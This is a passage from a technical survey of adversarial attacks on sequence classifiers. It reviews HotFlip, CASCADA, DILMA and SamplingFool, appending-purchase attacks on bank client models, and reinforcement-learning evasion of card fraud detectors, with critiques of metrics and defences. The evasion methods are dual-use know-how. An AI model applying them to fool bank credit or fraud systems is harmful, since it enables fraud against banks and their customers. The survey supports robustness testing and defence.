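Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made a closer comparison on four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They picked random positions in 300 encyclopedia passages and used HotFlip to find damaging tokens for those positions. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. They measured each model's average next-token prediction loss, which rises as the text becomes harder to predict.

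| Model | 5% changed: random | 5% changed: HotFlip | 30% changed: random | 30% changed: HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

GPT-2's loss on the clean passages was 3.92. With 5% of the tokens changed, HotFlip raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random tokens did. Some of the increase may reflect how unlikely the new tokens are in their places. But HotFlip also changed the text the models then wrote more than random tokens did, in all six models and at both damage levels.

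The researchers also compared GPT-2's internal states on clean and damaged passages, layer by layer. The states were least similar when the damage was random characters or typos, and more similar when neighbouring tokens were shuffled. The difference arises partly because a typo can change the number of tokens and shift everything after it. Replacing one token with another avoids that problem, and in that comparison HotFlip again changed the internal states more than random tokens did.

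The study measured loss and changes in the output rather than classification accuracy, and it used small models from 2019 and 2024. Its results probably understate how effective a full search could be, because HotFlip could choose the replacement tokens but not their positions.

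## Attacking sequences of codes with generative models

Word-replacement attacks need a list of possible substitutes and someone who can judge whether the changed text still means the same thing, but attackers who alter bank transaction records have neither.

The token 4814_1030_3, from the gender-prediction data described earlier, shows the difficulty. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) defines code 4814 as telecommunication services, including mobile phone service and prepaid calling cards. The other two parts give the transaction type and payment size, so the token stands for a fairly small payment to a phone company.

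A person can see that 4814_1030_4 is almost the same purchase for slightly more money. In the model's vocabulary, though, the two tokens are separate entries, so the model has to learn any similarity between them in training. Visa's manual lists similar merchants for many codes, and for 4814 it lists 4812, which covers shops that sell telephones. But the manual compares businesses, so an attacker can't use it to judge whether a client who pays a phone bill every month would plausibly buy a telephone every month instead.

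In two papers from 2020, Fursov and colleagues train a generative model on real records to learn which sequences are plausible, then use it to suggest changes. One paper presents two random searches and a gradient-based attack called CASCADA, and the other presents SamplingFool and DILMA. The attacks rely on a substitute model, so the attacker needs data like the target's but no access to the target.

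### A model trained to repair damaged sequences

The generator in the CASCADA paper consists of two networks. An encoder turns a sequence *x* into a list of numbers *z*, its hidden representation, and a decoder turns such a list back into a sequence. The researchers trained the networks to restore sequences they had damaged by swapping, deleting, replacing or inserting random tokens. This training needs no labels, and the networks must learn which codes tend to occur together in order to detect which token is out of place.

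The attacker encodes a record *x* as a point *z*, moves *z* a little and decodes the new point. The decoder turns any point into a sequence of real tokens, whereas a small step from the embedding of a single word usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word. However, a point close to *z* may not decode to a sequence close to *x*.

In the experiments, each attack produced 100 candidates. If the substitute model misclassified any of them, the attack returned the misclassified candidate with the fewest edits. Otherwise, it returned the candidate with the lowest score for the correct class.

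### Two random walks

The simplest way to move *z* is to add random noise to each of its numbers. The random walk attack does this 100 times, starting from the original record each time and making no use of the results of earlier attempts.

The Markov chain attack starts each step from wherever the previous one ended. It adds noise, decodes the new point and calculates

α = exp(−*w*/σ_wer − *s*/σ_class).

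Here *w* is the edit distance from the original record, and *s* is 1 if the predicted class is unchanged and 0 if it has changed. The two σ settings control how heavily the attack penalises edits and unchanged predictions. The attack then moves to the new point with probability α and otherwise stays where it was.

Suppose σ_wer is 4 and σ_class is 1. A candidate with two edits has a 61% chance of acceptance if it changes the prediction and a 22% chance if it doesn't. A candidate with eight edits that changes the prediction has a 14% chance.

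The Metropolis rule, which is standard for such walks, compares the new point with the current one and always accepts an improvement, whereas the rule in the CASCADA paper depends only on the new point. If the current sequence has eight edits and the new one has two, and both change the prediction, the walk still has a 39% chance of staying where it is.

### CASCADA and the learned edit distance

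Both walks are slow because every step requires the decoder to write out a sequence. CASCADA postpones the decoding and uses gradients to move *z*. It looks for the point that minimises

*C*ₛ(*z*) + λ · WER_deep(*z*, *z*₀).

*C*ₛ is the score a substitute classifier assigns to the correct class directly from the hidden representation. WER_deep estimates how much of the sequence has changed from the starting point *z*₀, and λ sets the weight of this estimate.

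For example, suppose the correct class has a score of 0.9 at the start and 0.4 at another point with an estimated distance of 0.2. With λ = 1, CASCADA's total falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the new point is better. With λ = 3, the total rises to 1.0, so leaving the record unchanged is better.

The attack has to estimate the edit distance because the true distance has no useful gradient. As *z* moves, the decoded sequence stays the same until a whole token changes at once. The researchers therefore trained a network *M* to predict the normalised distance between two sequences, using about two million pairs. Some pairs consisted of a sequence and a damaged copy, and others of two unrelated sequences.

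The formula in the paper is

WER_deep(*z*, *z*′) = ½(cos(*M*(*z*), *M*(*z*′)) + 1).

The formula can't be right as printed. Two identical sequences have a cosine of 1, so it gives them a distance of 1 instead of 0. Minimising this distance would push the attack away from the original record. A minus sign before the cosine would fix this, so the formula may contain a misprint.

The average error of the learned distance was 0.15. In a record of ten transactions, that is one and a half tokens, so the estimate can't reliably distinguish one edit from two.

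### SamplingFool: draw many, keep the best

An encoder has to compress a whole record into one list of numbers. The DILMA paper avoids this by using a masked language model, which gives separate probabilities for the token at each position. Fursov and colleagues trained a small transformer of this kind from scratch on each transaction dataset. They hid about half the tokens, replaced another tenth with random ones, and trained the model to predict the originals.

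SamplingFool runs a record through this model and draws new sequences from the probabilities. It usually raises the temperature above 1, which makes less likely tokens more common in the draws. As before, it then selects the sequence with the fewest edits among those that fool the substitute, or the one with the lowest score for the correct class if none do. SamplingFool doesn't use the substitute to generate the sequences, so it finds adversarial examples only by chance. It was meant as a baseline for DILMA.

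### DILMA: adjusting the model for each record

DILMA uses the same language model but changes it during the attack. For each record, it starts with a fresh copy and repeats these steps:

1. Run the record through the language model to get probabilities for every position.
2. Draw a sequence, using the Gumbel-softmax method so that gradients can pass through the draw.
3. Have the substitute model score the sequence, and estimate its edit distance from the original with a learned distance model.
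4. Combine the two results into a loss, and adjust the language model's last layers to reduce it.
5. Draw new sequences from the adjusted model and add them to the list of candidates.

GBDA, the gradient attack by Guo and colleagues, adjusts a table of token probabilities, while DILMA adjusts the network that produces them. GBDA also has loss terms that encourage fluency and preserve meaning, which DILMA lacks. DILMA depends on the language model's original training to keep the sequences plausible, even though each adjustment moves the model away from that training.

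The loss is

*L* = β(1 − *DL*)² − log(1 − *C_y*),

where *DL* is the estimated number of edits and *C_y* is the substitute's score for the correct class. The first part is zero when there is exactly one edit, the smallest change that can fool a classifier. The second part shrinks as the correct class loses score. The setting β determines how much weight the number of edits gets.

A large β can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose there are two classes, and DILMA compares these sequences:

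| Edits | *C_y* | Fools the substitute? | Loss | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | Yes | β + 0.36 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.6 | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The loss is lower for the sequence that fools the substitute only when β is below 0.56. The researchers chose β separately for each data set, with values from 1 to 10. At 10, which they used for the gender data, a sequence with one edit has a lower loss than any sequence with two, unless the substitute gives the correct class a score above 99.99%.

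This does less harm than it could because the loss only guides the adjustments. The final selection does not use the loss and prioritizes candidates that fool the substitute. If DILMA draws the two-edit sequence in the table, it will still choose that sequence over the other one.

### Two scores called NAD

An attack could easily change the prediction by replacing every purchase in a record, so a success rate alone is not very informative. Both papers therefore use a score called normalised accuracy drop (NAD), which gives less weight to a changed prediction when the attack needed more edits. The two papers define NAD differently.

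In the CASCADA paper, a changed prediction earns

(*L* − WER) ÷ (*L* − 1),

where *L* is the length of the original or the altered sequence, whichever is longer. In the DILMA paper, it earns

1 ÷ WER.

In both papers, NAD is an average over the test records, and a record whose prediction does not change scores zero. The CASCADA paper includes only records that the target classified correctly before the attack, while the formula in the DILMA paper includes all of them.

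The table shows the credit for one changed prediction.

| Edits | CASCADA paper, 10 tokens | CASCADA paper, 100 tokens | DILMA paper, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

An attack that changes every prediction with four edits to a 100-token record would score 0.97 in one paper and 0.25 in the other. The two papers' scores therefore can't be compared, even when the attack and the data set have the same names.

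Neither version separates the success rate from the number of edits. In the DILMA paper, a NAD of 0.5 could mean that the attack changed half of the predictions with one edit each, or all of them with two edits each.

### Results for the walks and CASCADA

The target in the CASCADA paper was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, which used token counts weighted by each token's rarity, and the substitute was an LSTM. The table compares the attacks with HotFlip on the gender data and AG News. "Changed" is the normalised edit distance.

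| Attack | Gender: accuracy drop | Gender: changed | Gender: NAD | AG News: accuracy drop | AG News: changed | AG News: NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 40 points | 56% | 0.33 | 66 points | 70% | 0.27 |
| Markov chain | 55 points | 72% | 0.33 | 72 points | 76% | 0.27 |
| CASCADA | 32 points | 20% | 0.43 | 62 points | 39% | 0.49 |
| HotFlip | 26 points | 10% | 0.62 | 67 points | 22% | 0.72 |

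HotFlip has the best NAD on both data sets. Fursov and colleagues argue that NAD overemphasizes the number of edits, and that their own attacks do better when accuracy and plausibility are considered together. HotFlip's sequences were less plausible. On the gender data, their log perplexity was 5.15, compared with 4.28 for the Markov chain and 4.49 for CASCADA.

According to the paper, the attacks were tuned to make similar numbers of edits, but the table shows otherwise. The average record in the gender dataset has about ten transactions, so HotFlip changed about one and the Markov chain about seven. A record with seven of its ten transactions changed may look plausible, but the change is not small. The larger drop in accuracy under the Markov chain is therefore weak evidence that it is the better attack.

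On AG News headlines, HotFlip often inserted the same few words, turning "nokia plots enterprise move" into "nokia plots economy economy". CASCADA changed the same headline to "nokia steers enterprise move", which is a good paraphrase. But it also turned "determined jones jumps into finals" into "ibm music jumps into match", and a reader might no longer be sure that this story is about sport.

The encoder-decoder can also take a list of permitted changes as an extra input. This would be useful for bank records, where an attacker can add purchases but not delete them. On AG News, CASCADA reduced accuracy by 62 points when the list allowed only adding tokens and by 61 points when it allowed only swapping them.

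The result for swaps is suspicious, because changing the order of words can't affect the target's prediction if it counts only single words. The target may also have counted short phrases, but more likely the decoder didn't follow the list strictly and made other changes too. If so, a tester would have to check every output against the rules.

### Results for SamplingFool and DILMA

The target in the DILMA paper was a GRU, a type of recurrent network, trained on all the training data. The substitute was a convolutional network trained on half of it. The researchers measured NAD before and after adversarial training, a defence in which they added 5,000 adversarial examples with their correct labels to the target's training data and retrained the target.

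The table gives NAD, as defined in the DILMA paper, before and after retraining. The last row shows results for a version of DILMA that draws additional sequences from the adjusted language model.

| Attack | AG News | Film reviews (SST-2) | Client's age | Client's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.78 → 0.39 | 0.84 → 0.14 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.10 |
| SamplingFool | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
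| DILMA | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| DILMA with sampling | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.82 |

Before retraining, HotFlip was the strongest attack on three of the four data sets. On the gender data, it changed almost every prediction, nearly always with a single token. Retraining then made it almost useless there, while DILMA with sampling lost only 0.01. (On insurance claims, NAD was low for every attack from the start.)

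A likely reason is that HotFlip relies on a few powerful tokens, just as it kept using "economy" in the headlines. After 5,000 examples, the target has been trained on those tokens with the correct label many times and learns to give them less weight. Sequences drawn from a language model contain a much wider range of changes, so there is no short list of tokens to learn.

The researchers probably did not rerun the attacks' search against the retrained model. The paper reports that each attack's average number of edits was the same before and after retraining, and a new search would be unlikely to produce exactly the same number. HotFlip's 0.10 therefore shows that the old kind of attack stopped working, but an attacker with access to the new model's gradients might find other powerful tokens.

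SamplingFool did better than DILMA on the age data, which is surprising because it doesn't direct its changes toward a wrong prediction. Fursov and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the target model. SamplingFool lowered the correct class's score by an average of only 0.15 on this data, which suggests that many clients were close to the border between two age groups, where almost any edit could change the prediction.

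The distance term in DILMA's loss also seems to have mattered little. With β set to 0, which removes the term, NAD went from 0.46 to 0.45 on the gender data and from 0.43 to 0.51 on the film reviews. Even with the term, DILMA changed an average of 2.7 tokens per gender record, compared with 1.0 for HotFlip and 1.3 for SamplingFool.

The researchers also trained a second network to distinguish adversarial sequences from ordinary ones. They measured its performance with ROC AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial sequence as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. On the gender data, the detector scored 0.99 against HotFlip, 0.69 against SamplingFool and 0.83 against DILMA, with or without the additional sampling. The paper describes the scores for SamplingFool and DILMA as only slightly better than guessing, which understates how well the detector recognized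 DILMA's output here. However, the detector scored 0.65 against DILMA without the distance term, so adjusting the language model does not always make its output easier to recognize.

### Do the samples keep their meaning?

One of the classifiers DILMA attacked sorted questions by the kind of answer they need. DILMA changed "how did socrates die" to "how did jaco die". The meaning changed because the new question is about a different person, but it is still about how someone died, so the correct class is the same. The altered question therefore counts as an adversarial example if it fools the classifier.

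Other changes do affect the correct label. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, tested DILMA on RoBERTa. The attack turned the film review "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which is mostly praise. In a test of identifying what the user wanted, it changed "i wanna play the movie" to "i wanna play the games". The classifier may well be right to change its answer. Replacing "call a cab" with "find a taxi", however, left the request intact.

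Crowd workers labelled 200 altered film reviews, with five people reading each one. Their majority vote matched the official label about 70% of the time for DILMA and 72% for HotFlip. The paper doesn't give a figure for unchanged reviews, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement the attacks caused. DILMA cut RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews from 94% to 57%, but because people disagreed with the official label on about 30% of the DILMA reviews they read, many of the model's supposed errors may have been correct answers.

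This also suggests a less flattering explanation for DILMA's resistance to adversarial training. If an edit really turns a negative review into a positive one, retraining the model with the label "negative" trains it on a wrong label. The model may keep predicting "positive" because that is correct, and NAD would stay high even though the attack had found no weakness.

The resistance was also less consistent in the 2021 study. After retraining, NAD for DILMA with the distance term fell only from 0.21 to 0.17 on film reviews from SST-2, but from 0.022 to 0.004 on AG News and from 0.052 to 0.020 on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. PWWS, the thesaurus attack from 2019, did better than DILMA on Rotten Tomatoes both before retraining (0.102) and after (0.072).

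#### Measuring plausibility without a reader

Nobody can label transaction records by reading them, so a later paper by Fursov and colleagues measures how realistic the new tokens are in three ways. Diversity is the number of different tokens the attack uses, divided by the vocabulary size. Repetition is the share of new tokens that already occur elsewhere in the client's record. The third measure is the perplexity of the whole sequence.

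The table shows results for one age dataset. The gradient attack moves a token's embedding in the direction that raises the loss, then picks the nearest real token. The last two rows are random baselines that don't use the classifier.

| Source of the new tokens | Diversity | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamplingFool | 0.62 | 0.80 | 4.28 |
| Gradient attack | 0.15 | 0.57 | 4.71 |
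| Random, in proportion to how common each token is | 0.37 | 0.99 | 3.02 |
| Random, all tokens equally likely | 0.99 | 0.47 | 7.49 |

SamplingFool looks more realistic than the gradient attack by all three measures. But drawing common tokens more often, without a language model, scored even better on repetition and perplexity. The measures can therefore detect strange codes, but a good score doesn't show that the purchases make sense together. It also doesn't show that the client could have made those purchases, since SamplingFool may replace ones that the bank has already recorded.

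### Other ways to search, and larger generators

An attacker can also search over codes without a generative model. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) turns the choice between categories into a continuous problem and solves it with gradients, much as GBDA does for text. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next query. The attack keeps updating its estimate of which positions matter. On text and protein sequences, it succeeded more often than earlier attacks, with fewer queries and smaller changes.

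The tokens in protein sequences, like those in transactions, are codes with no everyday synonyms. But this attack has to query the target, which may be difficult for a bank's client. It also has no generator to keep the records plausible, so a tester would have to check plausibility separately.

DILMA is slow because it adjusts a language model for every record. *GENADA* (2026) instead trains a generator once, then uses it to alter new inputs without computing the target's gradients. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, add a detector to the attack's loss to search for changes that fool the classifier without triggering the detector. Both methods are for time series, whose numeric values can change by small amounts. Applying them to merchant codes would again require something like Gumbel-softmax.

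Attacks on text can also use a diffusion model, which generates a sequence by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an early attack of this kind that worked with embeddings and a substitute classifier. It reports that nobody has yet published an attack on text classifiers using a diffusion model that works directly with tokens.

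The generators available for bank records have become much larger since 2020. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that the financial company Revolut trained on banking events. Like SamplingFool's small transformer, they were trained to predict hidden parts of a record. The training data covered 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow. Nubank, Visa and Featurespace have trained models that predict a client's next transaction. Such models would suit an attacker who can only add new purchases.

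A model of this size should give a much better idea of which purchases are plausible. PRAGMA could not simply replace the model in SamplingFool, because it splits each event into several tokens instead of using a single code such as 4814_1030_3. An attack would have to change those tokens together to keep the event consistent. Outsiders are unlikely to have billions of banking records to train on, so the institutions that own these models are in the best position to use them for testing.

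## Testing models of bank transactions and fraud

A bank client can add purchases to their transaction record but can't edit past ones. Each purchase costs money, and the client can't test it on the bank's hidden model first. In 2020, Fursov and colleagues ran attacks on bank records that could change any transaction. Their 2021 study also tested attacks that only add new ones.

A small purchase is unlikely to change whether someone will default on a loan, so the correct answer normally stays the same.

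### Adding purchases to a client's record

Fursov and colleagues used four data sets from three financial institutions. In two of them, Age 1 and Age 2, the model predicts which of four age groups a client belongs to. In the third it predicts whether a client will leave the bank, and in the fourth whether a client will default on consumer credit. The researchers trained the target model on 65% of each data set and the attacker's substitute model on the other 35%. This split is generous to the attacker, since even in the smallest data set 35% means the labelled histories of 1,750 other clients.

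Some of their attacks replace existing transactions, and others only append new ones. The appending attacks choose the new tokens in three ways:

- Sampling together: a language model fills all the new places at once. The attack draws many versions and keeps the one that works best on the substitute.
- Sampling one by one: the attack adds a single token, choosing the one that most lowers the substitute's score for the correct class, and then moves on to the next.
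- Gradients: the attack puts arbitrary tokens at the end and uses the substitute's gradients to swap them for more damaging ones, either in turn or all together.

The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same when the target and the substitute were both GRUs. The number of added transactions is in brackets.

| Data set | Accuracy before the attack | Sampling together | Sampling one by one | Gradients |
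|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 56% | 49% (2) | 45% (2) | 47% (4) |
| Age 2 | 66% | 25% (2) | 12% (2) | 19% (4) |
| Client leaving | 67% | 62% (2) | 55% (2) | 46% (4) |
| Credit default | 86% | 73% (6) | not given | 44% (6) |

Two new purchases were enough to change 88% of the predictions on Age 2. On credit default, six purchases changed 56%, although the paper gives the average history as 268 transactions. (That average is hard to square with the paper's totals of 3.1 million transactions and 332,216 clients, which make about nine each.)

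Being unable to change past transactions hindered the attacker surprisingly little. For credit default prediction, appending six transactions left 44% of the predictions unchanged, so it worked better than a gradient attack that replaced about eight existing transactions and left 67% unchanged.

#### Reading the results with care

Only one of the 23 combinations of attack and data set that Fursov and colleagues report supports their claim that changing two tokens or fewer on average fools the model with a probability of at least 0.8. That combination is sampling one by one on Age 2. Two other attacks on Age 2 reach a probability of 0.8, but with about 3.5 and 4 edits.

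Even the 88% is doubtful. When an attack adds exactly two tokens to every record, the study's NAD score should be half the share of changed predictions. For sampling together on Age 2, that gives (1 − 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.375, and the paper reports 0.38. For sampling one by one, it gives (1 − 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.44, but the paper reports 0.39, which would fit 22% of predictions being unchanged. The scores for the other appending attacks agree to within about 0.01, so either the 0.12 or the 0.39 is probably a misprint.

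The paper calls the share of unchanged predictions "adversarial accuracy" and describes it as the share that the model classifies correctly after the attack. The formula, however, compares the new prediction with the old one and ignores the correct answer. The difference matters for models that were often wrong to begin with. Take the gradient attack on client leaving, which changed 54% of the predictions of a model with 67% accuracy. If it changed right and wrong predictions equally often, the accuracy afterwards would be

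0.67 × 0.46 + 0.33 × 0.54 ≈ 0.49.

The model would have lost 18 percentage points of accuracy, much less than a reader might expect from "54% fooled", because with only two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it right.

#### When the substitute is a poor copy

A client who doesn't know what kind of model the bank uses may train a different kind. The next table gives the share of predictions that the gradient attack left unchanged under four conditions. In the first condition, the attacker has the target model itself.

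| Data set | Target itself | GRU, attacked through another GRU | LSTM, attacked through a convolutional network | Convolutional network, attacked through a GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 0% | 47% | 30% | 2% |
| Age 2 | 5% | 19% | 80% | not given |
| Client leaving | 35% | 46% | 43% | 53% |
| Credit default | 14% | 44% | 64% | 50% |

Hiding the model helped the bank on every data set. On Age 2, it helped more when the attacker's substitute model had a different architecture from the target. Sampling together then did worse than the gradient attack and left 82% of predictions unchanged. Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks get markedly weaker when the two architectures differ, but on Age 1 the gradient attack did better with a different architecture than with a matching one. The targets also differ between columns, so some of these gaps may reflect the target rather than the mismatch.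 A tester should try several substitutes and report the most damaging result, because a bank can't assume the attacker will choose a weak one.

The researchers suspect that appended tokens work because recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, since the attack also changed 98% of a convolutional network's predictions on Age 1.

#### How much the purchases have to cost

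The attack on Age 1 did not require expensive purchases, which makes it more worrying. The researchers appended one transaction and varied the limit on its amount. The share of predictions that stayed the same was 9% with a limit of 300, 20% with 1,000, 1% with 10,000 and 4% with 100,000. Higher limits helped the attack a little, but not consistently, so the kind of merchant seems to matter much more than the amount.

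These figures are hard to reconcile with the first table, in which four appended transactions left 47% of the predictions on Age 1 unchanged. The paper doesn't state which target and substitute models it used to test amounts, and an easier pair could explain the difference. The test is therefore stronger evidence that amounts matter little than that one purchase is enough to change a prediction.

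For models predicting whether clients would leave, short transaction histories were easier to attack, and successful attacks on long ones required adding more transactions. A bank may therefore want to report results for new clients separately.

#### Recognising the added purchases

The first of two defences Fursov and colleagues tried was adversarial training. On the Age 2 data set, retraining the target model with about 15,000 adversarial examples made it resistant to most of the attacks, but that is more than twice the number of clients in the data set. SamplingFool, which draws replacements from a language model, still worked after retraining, but less well.

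The second defence was a separate network that labelled each record as genuine or attacked. The table shows its accuracy on data that was half genuine and half attacked, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appending, sampling together | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Appending, gradients | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |
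| Replacing, SamplingFool | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| Replacing, gradients | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |

The attacks that a client could carry out were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because all their changes are in the same place. The gradient attack also reused the same few purchases, with only about 15 of the 187 merchant codes on Age 1, and 89% of its new tokens did not appear elsewhere in the client's history. Its sequences had a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 7.5 for sequences with completely random replacement tokens.

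Far fewer than half of a bank's records would be attacks, which makes detection harder than the table suggests. If a detector is right 99% of the time and one client in 1,000 attacks the model, then among 100,000 clients it would catch 99 of the 100 attackers but also flag 999 honest clients. Only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. The attacks in this study were also not designed to evade the detector.

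### A contest between attackers and defenders

Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, had teams compete to attack and defend a model that predicts credit default. Attackers could change at most ten of each client's 300 transactions. The new amounts had to stay within the range normally seen for the merchant code, narrowed slightly to avoid disputes over borderline amounts. These rules keep each payment believable but allow changes to past transactions, which a client couldn't make.

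The researchers used ROC AUC to measure how well the model distinguished defaulters from clients who repaid. With full access to the model, the best team lowered the score from about 0.69 to 0.25 in roughly two weeks, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the teams then attacked one another's hidden models, the average drop was only about 0.05.

The table shows part of a more systematic comparison that the researchers ran later. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

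| Defended model | No attack | Search guided by the basic network | Search guided by the single boosting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network (GRU) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Network averaged over random samples of the transactions | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Single boosting model | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Several boosting models with a filter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Each search greatly reduced the performance of the model that guided it but had little effect on the other kind. The filter in the last row removes transactions that look like the work of an attacker before the record reaches the boosting models. It held up best overall, but the researchers trained it on some of the attacks and never ran a search against the filtered model. Zaytsev and colleagues call concealing the model the most effective defence, and their results support that as long as the model stays secret.

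Banks and payment companies now use much larger models than any of these. According to *CADENCE*, Visa's TREASURE learned to predict the next purchase from six billion card transactions. Revolut's models, by Ostroukhov and colleagues, take as input clients' payments, their communications and their movements in the app. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a card-payment model that combines transaction histories with links between accounts. In production, its loss rate was 38% lower than a boosting model's when each could intervene in 0.5% of cases.

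A new purchase changes only part of such a model's input, which may make the attack harder. But the 2021 study and the competition used small models whose input was little more than merchant codes, amounts and times, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well attacks would work on the newer systems.

### Whether an altered record could exist

In fraud detection, the attacker wants a fraudulent payment to pass as genuine and can choose much of that payment freely. But detectors also use summaries of earlier payments, such as their number and total over the past week, which the attacker can't set directly.

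*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains why the usual attacks fail when a fraud detector uses summaries of payments. An algorithm that adjusts the summaries one by one may produce a record with three payments, a total of €300 and an average of €50, which no set of payments could match. The researchers instead started from complete payments, computed the summaries and checked the result with a substitute model. Their attacks evaded detection 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector.

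*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked a logistic regression without such a check. The model was trained on a public set of card payments, whose publishers had replaced most fields with 28 numbers, each a mixture of several fields, to protect the cardholders. The attack shifted each of these numbers by about 2.2. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%, but nobody can tell whether the altered numbers correspond to payments anyone could make.

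The recall also stopped falling once the shift exceeded 2.2. This is odd for a linear model, because pushing every number further in the same direction should keep lowering the fraud score. One possible cause is that the model gave some frauds a probability so close to 1 that their gradients rounded to zero, in which case the attack would not have changed them. Testers who see a plateau like this should check that the attack is working before concluding that the model is robust.

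### FRAUD-RLA: learning from blocked payments

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a card payment into three groups, based on what a fraudster is likely to know and control. The fraudster controls some features, such as the amount. Others, such as details of the card, the fraudster knows but can't change. The fraudster doesn't know the rest, usually because they depend on earlier payments by the cardholder or at the same terminal.

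They also drop the requirement that a change should be hard to notice, because investigators look at only the few payments that the system flags. However, every query is an attempted fraud, and a failed one can get the card blocked. The fraudster therefore aims to succeed often from the start, not just to find one pattern that eventually works.

FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each payment is a complete episode:

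1. The program receives the known features.
2. A small neural network turns them into a probability distribution over the controllable features, including how these features vary together.
3. The program draws values from the distribution and submits the payment.
4. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it.
5. The program adjusts the network to make successful choices more likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each adjustment to keep learning stable.

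The attack needs no original payment to modify and no training data. The researchers compared it with an imitation attack, which needs a sample of genuine payments so that it can draw values resembling them.

The detector combined a classifier with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows the share of frauds that got through on simulated card data, averaged over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts. The imitation columns show the best of several versions.

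| Features the attacker neither controls nor knows | Random forest: first 300 | Random forest: first 4,000 | Random forest: imitation | Neural network: first 300 | Neural network: first 4,000 | Neural network: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 75% | 86% | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Terminal's history | 12% | 53% | 57% | 64% | 91% | 60% |
| Customer's history | 32% | 74% | 66% | 79% | 92% | 75% |
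| Both histories | 24% | 28% | 26% | 80% | 97% | 33% |

The last row is closest to the situation the researchers consider realistic. There, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, resisted FRAUD-RLA fairly well. It let through 28% of the attack's frauds, while the forest alone missed 18% of ordinary frauds in the test data. The neural network let through 97% of the attack's frauds, even though it was about as accurate as the forest on ordinary data, where it missed 19% of frauds.

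Strangely, the attack did better against the neural network when the attacker controlled fewer features. Perhaps the attacker then had less to learn and fewer ways to trigger the rule against extreme values.

The forest's advantage varied between data sets. On the same public card data that Fok and colleagues used, FRAUD-RLA succeeded 64% to 69% of the time against a forest, even when it controlled only a quarter of the features. The features in that data are abstract mixtures, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled. On two artificial data sets with well-separated classes, where the attacker again controlled a quarter of the features, FRAUD-RLA succeeded at most 7% of the time against a forest and at least 84% of the time against a neural network.

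Lunghi and colleagues do not claim that FRAUD-RLA is ready for use against a real bank. Their experiments had no categorical features, such as merchant codes, and no limit on how quickly payments could follow one another, and the data sets were balanced between fraud and genuine payments. The attack also needed many failed attempts to learn. Even with control of every feature, it had about 1,000 of its first 4,000 payments blocked by the random forest, which could mean 1,000 lost cards. Researchers running this kind of test should report the number of blocked attempts along with the success rate.

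### FraudBench: the same attack under different rules

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines how a test's result changes with the way invalid records are treated. It covers card fraud, online fraud and loan default. It tests single records, not sequences, so it has no equivalent of an attack in which a client adds purchases to a transaction history.

One of its data sets comes from the lending platform Lending Club. Each record includes the size of the loan, the interest rate, the term and the monthly instalment, which have to satisfy

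instalment = loan × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* ÷ ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1),

where *r* is the monthly interest rate and *t* is the number of months. For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is $332.14. If an attack raises the loan to $10,500 without raising the instalment to $348.75, a simple check can reject the record before the model sees it.

The researchers ran a gradient attack on a small neural network and handled the rules in four ways:

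- They ignored the rules.
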